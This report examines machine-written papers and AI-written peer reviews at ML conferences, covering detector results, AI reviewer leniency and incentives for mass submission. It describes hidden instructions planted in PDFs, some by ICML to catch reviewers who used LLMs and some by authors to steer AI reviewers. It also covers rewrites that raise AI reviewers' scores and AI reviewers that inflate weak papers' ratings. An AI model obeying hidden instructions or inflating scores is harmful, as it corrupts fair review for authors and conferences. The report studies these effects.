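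The comparison with FAccT is less direct, because the FAccT papers had all been accepted and the NeurIPS ones had only been submitted. If reviewers tend to reject machine-written papers, accepted papers will contain fewer of them. The 2022 papers do show that Pangram doesn't flag academic prose just for being argumentative. This matters because Karr and colleagues found that the share of recent abstracts Pangram flagged varied widely by field, from 2.1% in chemistry to 9.6% in computer science and 26.6% in theology.

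The 28.2% also depends heavily on window size. With 100-word windows, only 2.2% of the 2026 position papers scored 100%, and the share scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The share scoring at least 50% fell less, from 70.5% to 62.3%. These results better support the claim that most of the submissions contained a lot of machine-like prose than the claim that a machine wrote 28% of them outright. The chairs used the 100-word scores and other evidence to desk reject 178 papers.

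### ICLR and the wider literature

The main conferences had much less machine-written text, at least in 2025. Pangram scanned the ICLR 2026 submissions in November 2025. Emi reports that 61% were mostly human-written, 9% had more than half their text flagged, and "several hundred" were fully AI-generated. A daily.dev summary of a *Nature* news report puts the fully AI-generated share at 1% of 19,490 papers. That would be about 195 papers, or up to about 290 if the 1% was rounded down, so it barely fits "several hundred".

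ICLR had already desk rejected some fully generated papers and removed them from its website before Pangram collected the rest, so their true share of submissions was somewhat higher. The NeurIPS chairs cite the 1% as a share of accepted papers, but Pangram analyzed submissions.

Earlier scans covered only abstracts. Pangram's *AI Conference Papers are Increasingly Being Written by AI* gives 1.3% for NeurIPS 2023 and 4.9% for ICLR 2024. The 1% for ICLR 2026 doesn't show that machine writing declined, because that figure is for whole papers, and it is much easier to have a chatbot write a 200-word abstract.

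In *MELD*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) used their own detector of machine-written text to score 5.7 million sections from 1.3 million arXiv papers. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged about 1% of sections from before 2023. It flagged 4.1% of sections from 2023, 10.5% from 2024, 23.0% from 2025 and 25.4% from 2026 up to July.

Their detector also predicted that a model had polished or paraphrased most of the flagged sections and had written fewer than 2% from scratch. Conclusions, discussions and related work had changed more than methods and results. This looks more like researchers getting help with their writing than agents producing whole papers, but the predictions come from the same software as the flags, and nobody has checked them against what the authors did.

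In arXiv's artificial intelligence category, the flagged share fell from 47% in January 2026 to 30% in June. Researchers may be using LLMs less, but Li and colleagues suggest that newer models may write differently from the ones their detector was trained to recognise. If so, the flagged share could fall while the real share keeps rising.

### How flagged papers fared at one workshop

The most detailed figures on outcomes come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work, by examining their internals. The workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Its programme chairs, all specialists, often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. They ran every submission through Pangram, using the same version and 0.75 threshold as the NeurIPS chairs.

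Papers with more machine text did worse at every stage. Over 90% of spotlight papers, the workshop's top category, had fewer than a quarter of their windows flagged. Machine-text scores were higher in each lower category, down to the rejected and desk-rejected papers, and heavily flagged papers were much less likely to be accepted. Limited space doesn't explain this. Although the venue had room for only about 200 posters, the chairs accepted other papers that met their standard as virtual posters.

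The result for desk-rejected papers is partly circular, because the chairs had used Pangram to choose which abstracts to inspect. But one of the chairs then read each flagged paper, and they rejected only the 59 of the 801 that had an incomprehensible abstract or egregious fabricated references. The pattern among the remaining papers isn't circular in this way, although machines had also written some of the reviews, which may have obscured it.

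Solo-authored papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (about 190), which accounts for roughly a quarter of the workshop's growth. The share of submissions from people who were first author on more than one rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Both groups of papers had more machine text than average. We would expect this if some people were using AI to submit many papers, since an agent can do work that would otherwise need co-authors, who might have objected to the result. But a student without a supervisor may also work alone, and may rely on a chatbot because they have no one else to ask.

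The chairs asked authors for permission to publish examples of heavily flagged abstracts. Nearly all refused, although they had submitted the same abstracts to volunteer reviewers. They may have been embarrassed, or they may have disputed the label.

At ICLR the differences were smaller. Emi reports that average review scores in 2026 fell as the share of machine text in a submission rose. Li and colleagues split 19,064 ICLR submissions from earlier years into ten equal groups by how machine-like their abstracts were. Acceptance rates were roughly flat across the nine least machine-like groups. In the most machine-like group, the rate was 34.8% in 2024 and 39.2% in 2025, compared with about 40% and about 43% for papers in the middle. An abstract is a small sample of a paper, and those submissions date from before agents could do most of the research, so this gap may understate how well generated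 papers do now.

### Submissions with no qualified reviewer among the authors

ICLR has another indicator that doesn't depend on a detector. About 20% of submissions to its 2026 conference had no author on the reviewing committee, and ICLR desk rejected a quarter of these. The rest were accepted about half as often as other papers. With an overall acceptance rate of 27.4%, that works out to roughly 16% for those that went to review, against 31% for papers with a reviewer among the authors. Counting desk rejections, only about 12% of submissions with no author on the committee got in.

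That calculation is rough, because ICLR's published figures aren't quite consistent. A quarter of 20% of 19,525 submissions is about 976 papers, but ICLR reported only 779 desk rejections in total. ICLR must have counted differently in the two posts, perhaps because the total of 19,525 includes only submissions in a valid format.

The organisers say that many of these papers "clearly do involve low-quality / AI-generated content" and that many were excellent. About 15% had a single author. About 40% had authors who had submitted more than one such paper, which fits the workshop's finding about repeat submitters. The group also includes papers by newcomers to research and people from other fields, who could be expected to struggle at a machine learning conference even if they wrote every word themselves, so it would be wrong to treat the whole group as machine-written.

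### Manuscripts that call their own results placeholders

Some authors seem to release papers without reading their own tables. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, October 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and at least 13 arXiv papers, most of which describe some of their own results as provisional or made up. Nihar Shah, the TMLR editor who had interviewed authors about their submissions, found the papers with an automated search, read the matches and left out many ambiguous ones.

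The results table in one ICLR submission has the note "All numerical results are hypothetical and must be replaced with actual experimental results." Another submission has similar notes on seven tables, and one of those notes adds that the best results are in bold. A third has a gap in its abstract where the principal findings should be. An arXiv paper claims in its abstract that a method proved 100% of the problems in one test and 90.6% in another, but its table captions describe the numbers as a planning scenario and "not measured results".

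Shah cautions that the notes don't show whether anyone ran the experiments, used AI or meant to deceive. An author could have put in real numbers and forgotten to delete the note. Some entries on the list are much less serious than others. One submission uses zeros where the earlier work it cites had reported no margin of error, and two explain the abbreviation "TBD" without using it. Still, an instruction to replace the numbers before submission sounds very much like a chatbot addressing its user, and whoever wrote it, the named authors left it in the paper they submitted.

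The list doesn't show how common such papers are. Shah was collecting examples, did not have time to check all the matches on arXiv, and could find only papers that admitted the problem. A paper whose author deleted the notes and kept the invented numbers would not appear. The list also doesn't show whether reviewers would catch such papers, because Shah compiled it about a month after the submission deadline, from what authors had submitted rather than what the conference accepted.

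### Bad prose or bad research?

Reviewers might reject a machine-written paper because they dislike the prose or because the research is weak. The conference figures can't be used to tell which, because researchers who do careless work are probably also the most likely to submit a chatbot's prose unedited. At ICLR 2026, the organisers also ran a detector on every submission and told area chairs which papers contained a high proportion of machine text, which may have influenced some decisions.

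Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, offer some evidence that the research matters. They looked for six faults in how a paper's parts connect, such as tables that no other section mentions, earlier work cited without comparison, and results reported without concrete examples. They matched 390 AI-generated papers with human-written ones on the same problem. A measure combining the six faults identified the AI-generated paper in 85.9% of the pairs, compared with 68.7% for the best of the text detectors they tried, which did not include Pangram.

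They then applied the measure to ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Papers with more of these faults got lower ratings for soundness and contribution as well as presentation, and rejected papers had more of them than accepted ones in all nine years. Most of those papers predate ChatGPT, so the reviewers were marking down weaknesses that human authors also produce. The text detectors mostly did worse than chance at telling rejected papers from accepted ones.

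This makes it plausible that generated papers fail for the same reasons as weak human papers, but doesn't prove it. All the human papers in the matched pairs had been accepted at leading venues, so the measure may reflect how strong a paper is as much as whether a person or a machine wrote it. A direct test would take finished human papers, have a model rewrite half of them without changing the science, and send both versions to reviewers. None of these studies did that, so we can't rule out that reviewers are rejecting some good research because it sounds like a chatbot wrote it.

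The low acceptance rates also apply only to papers that a detector catches. As an invented example, suppose people submit 100 generated papers. Sixty contain obvious machine prose, and the conference accepts 10% of them, or six. The other 40 come from people who choose better projects, check the results and rewrite the text, and the conference accepts 30% of those, or 12. An organiser with a detector would report an acceptance rate of 10% for machine-written papers, when the true figure is 18%, and would count two-thirds of the accepted generated papers as human-written. Real estimates have the same bias, which will grow as more authors learn to disguise the prose or as models stop writing in a recognisable style.

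## Do AI-written reviews favour AI-written papers?

At ICLR 2026, far more reviews than papers appeared to be fully AI-written. AI-written reviews give AI-written papers higher scores than human reviews do. This seems to be mainly because AI-written reviews give higher scores to weak papers in general, and many AI-written papers are weak. The effect on acceptances is smaller and less certain, because an AI-written review is usually one of about four, and an area chair makes the decision.

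### How many reviews are machine-written?

Emi reports that Pangram classed 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 (15,899 of 75,800) as fully AI-generated and found at least some AI involvement in more than half. When Emi ran the same model on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, it classed none as fully generated. Reviewers who only polished their own text could account for some of the 21%, but probably not much. Even if reviewers had written all 75,800 reviews themselves and polished them with AI, the 3.1% error rate that Saha and colleagues measured would produce only about 2,350 false flags.

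ICLR let reviewers use an LLM for spelling and grammar, but using one to write a whole review could violate its code of ethics. The day after Emi's results appeared, ICLR (2025) reminded reviewers that they must disclose any use of an LLM and take responsibility for its output. If generated reviews were distributed randomly among papers with four reviews each, about 41% of papers would get exactly one and 20% would get two or more.

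Reviews for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop changed in a similar way. Almost all of them read as human-written in 2024, but by 2026 Pangram flagged 17% as entirely AI-written.

For its 2026 conference, ICML assigned each main track reviewer one of two policies. One banned LLMs completely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers looked for reviewers breaking the ban. They hid text in each PDF, invisible to human readers, that instructed any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by accident. A person then checked every match.

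The check caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their reciprocal reviewers were among the 506. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance of at least one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

Those 795 reviews were about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 written under the ban. The true share was certainly higher, since the method mainly catches people who give a model the whole paper and paste in its answer, and the method was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram on a sample of ICML reviews. Pangram classed only 52% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, and the rest as AI-generated or mixed.

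### Favouritism or leniency?

The workshop's chairs found 24 heavily machine-written papers that each had at least one review Pangram confidently classed as AI-generated and at least one it classed as human-written. On average, the AI-generated reviews scored these papers 1.38 points higher. Because the comparison is between reviews of the same paper, differences in quality between papers can't explain the gap. But all 24 papers were machine-written, so the result doesn't show whether AI reviewers favour machine-written papers or overrate every weak paper.

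Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, had enough data to compare the two explanations. They collected more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a language model. They called a text "LLM-aided" if the estimate was above 15%, so the term covers text that a model polished as well as text it generated. The table gives average ratings at ICLR 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10.

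| | Human review | LLM-aided review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-aided paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

LLM-aided reviews gave both groups of papers higher scores than other reviews did, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for LLM-aided papers than for human ones. After adjusting for research area, the difference was 0.376 points. On these figures alone, LLM-aided reviews appear to favour LLM-aided papers.

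Sharma and colleagues then compared reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had at least one human review and one LLM-aided review. They subtracted each paper's average human score from its average LLM-aided score. This difference averaged 0.340 points for LLM-aided papers and 0.244 for human papers. The apparent favouritism, measured as the gap between those two averages, shrank to 0.096 points, with only weak evidence that it was more than chance (p = 0.058).

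To find out why, they used one human review of each paper to measure its quality, then compared the remaining reviews. When the first review gave a paper 3 or less, LLM-aided reviews scored it 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other human reviews did. The gap disappeared for good papers. LLM-aided papers made up 6.2% of the papers rated 3 or less but only 2.2% of those rated 8 or more, so they benefited disproportionately from the leniency.

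This explanation fits the data well, but a small preference is still possible. Few papers counted as LLM-aided, and the team did find significant favouritism among papers of middling quality in one analysis, though not in the same-paper comparison.

Reviewers who use LLMs can ignore or change what the model suggests, so the team also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write complete reviews by itself. It gave nearly every ICLR paper a 6 or a 7. A reviewer that scores this way will seem to favour whichever group contains the worse papers. If human reviewers give one paper a 5 and another a 4.3, a model that gives both 6.5 is 1.5 points above the humans on the first and 2.2 points above on the second. GPT-4o's actual gaps were similar, at 1.6 points for human papers and 2.2 points for LLM-aided papers. Among accepted papers, where quality varied less, the two gaps were almost equal.

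The workshop's result probably has the same explanation. It used reviews that appeared to be machine-written throughout, and the heavily flagged papers did badly with human reviewers.

An AI reviewer can evidently be lenient even towards papers that are very unlikely to be machine-written. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), GPT-5-mini reviewed 1,441 papers from NeurIPS 2022 and ICLR 2023, all submitted before ChatGPT was released. It inflated the ratings of the weaker papers and stayed closer to human reviewers' ratings on the stronger ones.

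*LLM-REVal* (2025) offers some evidence that AI reviewers favour LLM-written papers. Three AI reviewers all scored LLM-written papers higher than matched human-written ones. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, the human-written papers won only 19% of direct comparisons. Two people then judged each of the 15 pairs where the AI reviewers had most strongly preferred the LLM-written paper. These human judges chose the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the LLM-written one 33.3% of the time.

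That works out to 17 judgments against ten, with three ties, which could easily be chance. Choosing the most extreme pairs also made disagreement more likely, because some of those gaps must have been due to chance. AI reviewers may well favour machine-written papers somewhat, but there is much stronger evidence that they are lenient towards weak papers.

AI reviewers do at least as well as human reviewers at some tasks. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper, whereas GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. But a model may identify an error and still recommend acceptance.

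### The randomised experiment at ICML

Reviewers who use LLMs may simply be more lenient, and studies of existing reviews can't fully rule this out. The ICML 2026 experiment is valuable because random assignment can rule it out.

ICML received 24,661 submissions that year, but only some were eligible for the experiment. Authors agreed to let reviewers use LLMs in the limited ways described above for 16,877 main track papers. Kim and colleagues randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to the ban and left the other 15,191 under the limited-use policy. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average score was 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the limited-use policy. Reviews under the limited-use policy were about 7% longer.

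The team also randomly assigned a policy to reviewers who were willing to work under either one. On the 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, the two groups' scores for the same paper differed by an average of 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

The experiment doesn't show that AI reviewing makes no difference, because neither of the two policies it compared allowed a model to judge a paper. Some reviewers also broke each policy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. Under the limited-use policy, 155 of 425 (36.5%) admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking a model to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Many blamed their workload or were unsure what was allowed. The true rates may be higher, because most reviewers didn't answer the survey and the organisers excluded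 anyone they had already caught.

Reviewers who ignored the ban made the two groups more alike. In a sample of reviews by the randomised reviewers, Pangram found AI text in 51.8% of those written under the ban and 64.6% of those written under the limited-use policy, a difference of about 13 percentage points. If an AI-written review scored a paper 0.3 points higher, the two groups' averages would differ by only 0.3 × 0.13, or about 0.04 points, which is well within the experiment's margin of error. Even an effect of half a point would be hard to rule out.

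Kim and colleagues reasonably argue that non-compliance can't fully explain the null result, because the policy did change how much reviewers used LLMs. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the limited-use policy used an LLM in some way, against 22.5% under the ban. With a gap of 69 percentage points, the experiment should have detected an average effect on review scores much above 0.1 points. It is therefore good evidence that ordinary help with reading and polishing barely changes scores, but it provides little evidence about reviewers who let a model decide. Its main comparisons also pool human-written and machine-written papers, so they can't reveal a preference for either.

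### Rewriting a paper for an AI reviewer

If AI reviewers respond to style, authors could raise their scores without improving their research. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) call this "paper laundering" in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, rewrite 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers without new experiments. The same two models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed both the original and rewritten versions. Across 24 combinations of models and instructions, the rewritten versions scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a 10-point scale.

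The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. Since GPT models had done all the rewriting, Baumann and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier findings that models prefer their own output. But the rewriting models sometimes added interpretations that the experiments didn't support, so the changes weren't purely cosmetic.

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) set stricter limits, allowing only superficial edits. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, both reviewed and edited 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service shared by the main language-processing conferences. After ten rounds of editing, 36% of the papers had higher scores and 22% had lower ones.

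Much of that movement was noise, since 27% of scores rose and 28% fell when the model reviewed the unedited papers again. The average gain from editing was statistically significant but small, at 0.20 standard deviations. When Hatzel and colleagues tried an instruction based on Baumann's, the gain was smaller and did not meet their threshold for significance. Scores also did not rise significantly overall when they allowed the editor to fabricate evidence. They suggest that the changes may have introduced contradictions, or that the model was reluctant to make things up.

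A third team, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text, in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*. Their main results come from 80 rejected papers, 40 human-written ones from ICLR 2025 and 40 AI-generated ones from Agents4Science. They collected eight reviews of each version of a paper, using GPT 5.4 Mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash as reviewers. They tried three kinds of rewording and counted a success when the scores rose by a statistically significant amount. Taking the best of the three, they succeeded with about 38% of papers. On a 10-point scale, those papers gained an average of 1.31 points from Gemini and 0.88 from GPT.

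These averages leave out the papers for which rewording failed, so the gain across all papers must have been much smaller. Some of the successes may also have been luck, because with three attempts per paper and a 5% chance of a false positive each time, up to 14% of papers could seem to benefit from rewording that did nothing. The most effective kind of rewording worked for four of 20 medical papers from *Nature Communications* with Gemini, and for one with GPT.

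Two of the three kinds of rewording inflated the AI reviewer's assessment more often for human-written papers than for AI-generated ones. The third, which exaggerated a paper's contribution, worked more often on AI-generated papers, at least among those the AI reviewer had initially rejected. Li and colleagues suggest that AI-generated papers may already read more like what AI reviewers prefer, which would leave less to gain from rewriting.

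Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. These instructions can produce extreme ratings, and most conferences desk-reject papers that contain them.

All three teams found that scores can rise without better research, but the gain varied a lot with the model and the instructions. Hatzel and colleagues did not test whether their edits work on human reviewers or on other models. An author who rewrites a paper this way is also relying on a model to review it, but people still write at least part of most ICLR reviews.

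### From a higher score to an acceptance

*The AI Review Lottery* (2024) provides the most direct estimate of how AI-assisted reviews affect acceptance decisions. It matched pairs of ICLR 2024 papers with similar topics, reviews and scores, where only one of the two had received an AI-assisted review. That review raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points on average, and by 4.9 points if the paper was borderline.

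A rough calculation from Sharma's figures gives a similar answer. Suppose one of a paper's four reviewers uses an LLM and so scores it 0.25 points higher, which raises the average by about 0.06. In the team's model of ICLR decisions, each extra point of average rating multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 28, so 0.06 points multiplies them by about 1.23. That would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to 55%. This may overstate the effect, because papers with higher averages also tend to be better, and area chairs can see that for themselves.

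A fully generated review inflates scores more, but mostly for papers with little chance of acceptance. If three human reviewers each give a paper 3 and a model gives it 6, the average is 3.75, which is still a clear rejection. If three human reviewers give it 5, 5 and 6, replacing a fourth score of 5 with a generated 6 raises the average from 5.25 to 5.5. This smaller increase could matter more if it gets the paper accepted, and because a conference can accept only so many papers, a better one could be rejected as a result.

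Two generated reviews of the same paper would be a bigger problem, because they are not independent opinions. In tests on 60 ICLR papers, Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, compared with 0.15 between AI and human scores and about 0.14 between the scores of different human reviewers. An area chair who sees two favourable reviews making similar points may take them for independent support. By the earlier estimate, about a fifth of ICLR 2026 papers could have had at least two generated reviews.

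Area chairs seem to follow AI-written reviews less closely than human ones. Sharma and colleagues found that 73.8% of LLM-aided reviews agreed with the final decision, compared with 77.7% of human reviews. Among LLM-aided reviews that disagreed with the decision on papers just below the acceptance threshold, 91.6% favoured a paper that the conference rejected. The gap was wider at ICLR 2026, where Baumann and colleagues studied 8,015 papers with both kinds of review. The average human score ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. Part of that difference arises because most papers have more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of more scores is more reliable.

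None of these studies randomly replaced a human review with a generated one to see whether the area chair's decision changed. Li and colleagues warn that inflated AI reviews could sway area chairs, but the scores in their experiments all came from models.

Area chairs also use LLMs. Sharma and colleagues estimate that up to 49% of ICLR 2025 meta-reviews were LLM-aided. Among papers with similar review scores, those with an LLM-aided meta-review had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. But area chairs don't appear to be letting the model decide. When the team had GPT-4o write meta-reviews for 230 papers from the papers' actual reviews, it accepted only 44, while the area chairs had accepted 107. Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may use a model for acceptances, where they mainly need to summarise the reviews, and write rejections themselves because those take more careful argument.

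## Does submitting many weak papers pay?

Luck plays a part in reviewers' decisions, so authors can improve their chances of an acceptance by submitting more papers. Raffel made this argument in 2021 about human-written papers. Some submissions are so bad that almost any committee would reject them, and a few are so good that any committee would accept them. The rest fall into what Raffel calls the "messy middle", where the decision is close to a coin flip. Outstanding papers are rare and take a long time to write, so an author who is rewarded for acceptances does best by writing many middling papers and resubmitting each one until it is accepted.

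Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, give some idea of how big the messy middle is. They used first-round ratings from ICLR reviewers from 2023 to 2027 to estimate how much of a rating reflects an opinion other reviewers would share. They call that shared opinion the paper's quality. They then simulated a conference that accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average rating.

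For about six in ten papers in the 2027 simulation, luck in the choice of reviewers typically shifted the rating by more than the gap between the paper's expected rating and the acceptance line. A paper of exactly borderline quality was accepted 41% of the time. The weakest papers were usually rejected, as Raffel would expect, but papers in the top tenth were also rejected one time in four, more often than in Raffel's account.

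### Three careful papers or thirty generated ones

If an author submits n papers and each has the same independent chance p of acceptance, the expected number of acceptances is n × p. The chance of getting at least k acceptances follows the binomial formula:

P(at least k) = the sum, from i = k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n papers get in.

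Suppose one researcher spends a year on three careful papers, each with a 40% chance of acceptance, while another has an AI system generate thirty papers with an 8% chance each. (These numbers are invented.) The careful researcher can expect 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 acceptances and has a 0.4³, or 6%, chance of getting all three papers accepted. The researcher using AI can expect 30 × 0.08 = 2.4 acceptances and has a 43% chance of getting at least three.

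The table shows what happens if the generated papers do better or worse than that.

| Papers submitted | Chance for each paper | Expected acceptances | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 careful | 40% | 1.2 | 78% | 6% |
| 30 generated | 2% | 0.6 | 45% | 2% |
| 30 generated | 4% | 1.2 | 71% | 12% |
| 30 generated | 8% | 2.4 | 92% | 43% |
| 30 generated | 14% | 4.2 | 99% | 81% |

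If each generated paper has a 4% chance of acceptance, the two researchers average the same number of acceptances, because one submits ten times as many papers at a tenth of the acceptance rate. But the generated papers are about twice as likely to produce three acceptances, since the careful researcher needs every paper accepted to reach three. At 2%, the careful researcher does better in every column.

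The table assumes that each paper is accepted or rejected independently of the others. But papers from the same AI system probably share strengths and weaknesses, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the system has a 20% chance of being good, in which case each paper has a 32% chance of acceptance, and an 80% chance of being poor, in which case each has only a 2% chance. The average chance is still 8%, and the expected number of acceptances is still 2.4. However, the chance of at least three acceptances falls from 43% to 22%, and the chance of none rises from 8% to 44%. This makes the plan much riskier for someone who needs publications by a particular date, though an author who sees the first batch fail can switch to a better system.

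None of the studies described so far measured how often fully generated papers get into the main track of a leading conference, but two figures from ICLR help narrow the range. About 12% of the 2026 submissions with no qualified reviewer among their authors were accepted, although that group includes many newcomers who did their own work. In the 2027 simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, 22% of accepted papers came from the bottom half by quality. At that share, a conference that accepts 32 of every 100 papers would take about seven from the bottom 50, so a bottom-half paper would have a 14% chance of acceptance. At a 28% acceptance rate, closer to ICLR's actual rate in 2026, the chance would be about 12%.

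These figures may be too high for careless generated papers. The simulation uses a model from *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, which says the model includes no low-effort submissions. But a generated paper that someone has checked and improved might do better than the average for the bottom half. An 8% chance seems plausible for a mix of the two, but it is not an estimate.

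Submitting many papers also costs money. If each paper has an 8% chance of acceptance, an author needs 12.5 papers on average to get one accepted. The systems described earlier cost from under $15 to about $1,250 a paper in model fees, so each acceptance would cost between about $190 and $15,600, not counting any large experiments. Almost anyone could afford the low end, but that figure comes from a 2024 system whose papers might have far less than an 8% chance.

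### Submitting the same paper again

A rejected paper can go to the next conference. If its chance of acceptance is p each time, its chance of getting in within r rounds is 1 − (1 − p)ʳ. A paper with a 14% chance per round has a 36% chance of getting in within three rounds, which take about a year if it goes to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in turn. Within ten rounds, the chance is 78%.

That calculation overestimates how many papers eventually get in if some have no chance of acceptance. Suppose half of them have a 28% chance in each round and the other half have none. The average chance in the first round is still 14%, but only 31% of the papers get in within three rounds and 48% within ten. Repeated rejection is evidence that a paper has no chance, so an author would do better to drop it and generate another.

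*A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models resubmission as a game. A prestigious conference announces its standard, and each author decides whether to submit there or settle for guaranteed acceptance somewhere less prestigious. Each round of delay makes an acceptance worth less to the author.

Suppose an acceptance at the top conference is worth V times as much as the certain option, and any acceptance keeps a fraction d of its value after each round. If the paper has a chance p of getting in each round, an author who resubmits until it does can expect a value of p × V ÷ (1 − d × (1 − p)). Resubmitting is better than the certain option whenever p is greater than (1 − d) ÷ (V − d). If V is 5 and d is 0.9, that threshold is about 2.4%. If acceptances lose value faster and d is 0.6, it rises to about 9%. A student who must apply for jobs next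 year therefore gains much less from resubmitting than someone with years to spare.

Zhang and colleagues define the "resubmission gap" as the difference between a conference's stated standard and the quality of the papers it eventually accepts. The gap is larger when the conference is more prestigious, authors are more patient, or reviewers are less accurate. In the simplest version of their model, authors know exactly how good their papers are, and every paper they choose to submit is eventually accepted, even though the conference rejects many papers in each round. Real authors are less certain, and many give up after bad reviews.

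Papers that take little effort to produce may also weaken one kind of screening before review. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, point out that authors partly reveal what they privately think of their work by where they send it. Someone who doesn't understand a generated paper has no informed opinion to reveal. They also have less reason to hold back a doubtful paper, because they put little work into it and have plenty of others.

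Resubmitting a rejected paper isn't gaming in itself. ICLR's chairs recognise that some junior researchers have a backlog of good papers because they got poor reviews at earlier conferences. Two committees often disagree about the same paper, so an author has good reason to resubmit a sound one after a single rejection.

### Does volume make reviewing more random?

Raffel also expected the strategy to reinforce itself. As people submit more middling papers, reviewers have less time for each and rely on shortcuts, such as whether a method gets the best score or looks "fancy enough". Decisions then become more random, which gives authors more reason to submit many papers.

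ICLR's ratings support part of this account. The number of reviewed papers with public ratings more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, from 4,833 to 11,423, but Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less, with the variance in their ratings falling from 2.27 to 2.05. Fewer papers stood out, as the share with an average rating of 6 or more, where 6 means just above the acceptance threshold, fell from 21% to 13%. With more papers close to the threshold, the same amount of disagreement decides more cases.

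We would expect this if authors were submitting more middling papers. But reviewers may instead have become more reluctant to give high scores, and Arbuzov and colleagues say the ratings can't be used to tell which happened. The steady level of disagreement among reviewers also doesn't show that they were reading as carefully as before, since hurried reviewers who all use the same shortcuts would agree with one another. Arbuzov and colleagues suspect a loop much like Raffel's, in which reviewing gets weaker as acceptance comes to mean less, but they say they can't test this with public ratings.

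### What an acceptance tells an evaluator

The chance that an accepted paper is sound depends on the mix of submissions as well as on the reviewers. Suppose reviewers accept 10% of weak papers and 30% of sound ones. If 50 of 1,000 submissions are weak, the conference accepts 5 weak papers and 285 sound ones, so 1.7% of accepted papers are weak. If 500 are weak, it accepts 50 weak papers and 150 sound ones, and the weak share rises to 25%. With 800 weak submissions, it reaches 57%.

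The reviewers are equally good in all three cases. By accepting sound papers three times as often, they always cut the odds that a paper is weak to a third of what they were among submissions:

odds that an accepted paper is weak = odds that a submitted paper is weak × (10% ÷ 30%)

An evaluator who learned to trust acceptances when weak submissions were rare would therefore trust them too much once weak submissions became common, even if reviewing had not changed.

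Reviewing at ICLR may have become less informative as well. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the share of accepted papers that came from the better half of submissions fell from 86% in 2023 to 78% in 2027, or from odds of about 6 to 1 to 3.5 to 1. The largest yearly drop came in 2027, when ICLR moved to a four-level rating scale. The 2027 papers also had about three reviews each when the data were collected, down from about four. The simulation uses only first-round ratings, while ICLR decides after rebuttals and discussion, when reviewers may correct mistakes.

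Evaluators judging a person face a harder problem because they see the acceptances but often not the rejections. In the earlier invented example, researchers submit either three careful papers or thirty generated ones that each have an 8% chance of acceptance. Suppose 50 of 1,000 job applicants submitted the generated papers and the other 950 submitted the careful ones. About 22 of the 50 and 61 of the 950 would have at least three acceptances. If a committee shortlisted only these people, 26% of the shortlist would have submitted generated papers, compared with 5% of all applicants.

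Real applicants differ in many more ways, and good researchers often have more than three papers because they work with others. But the example shows that counting acceptances can favour the people a committee most wants to avoid. If the committee knew how many papers each person had submitted, it could distinguish someone who had three of three accepted from someone who had three of thirty accepted. It can look up the number of submissions for ICLR, but not for NeurIPS if the author kept the rejections private.

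### The most prolific authors at ICLR

According to ICLR's chairs, fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers to the 2026 conference. Many of these authors had acceptance rates "substantially below" the overall rate, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. The chairs doubt that one person could contribute meaningfully to 20 papers at once.

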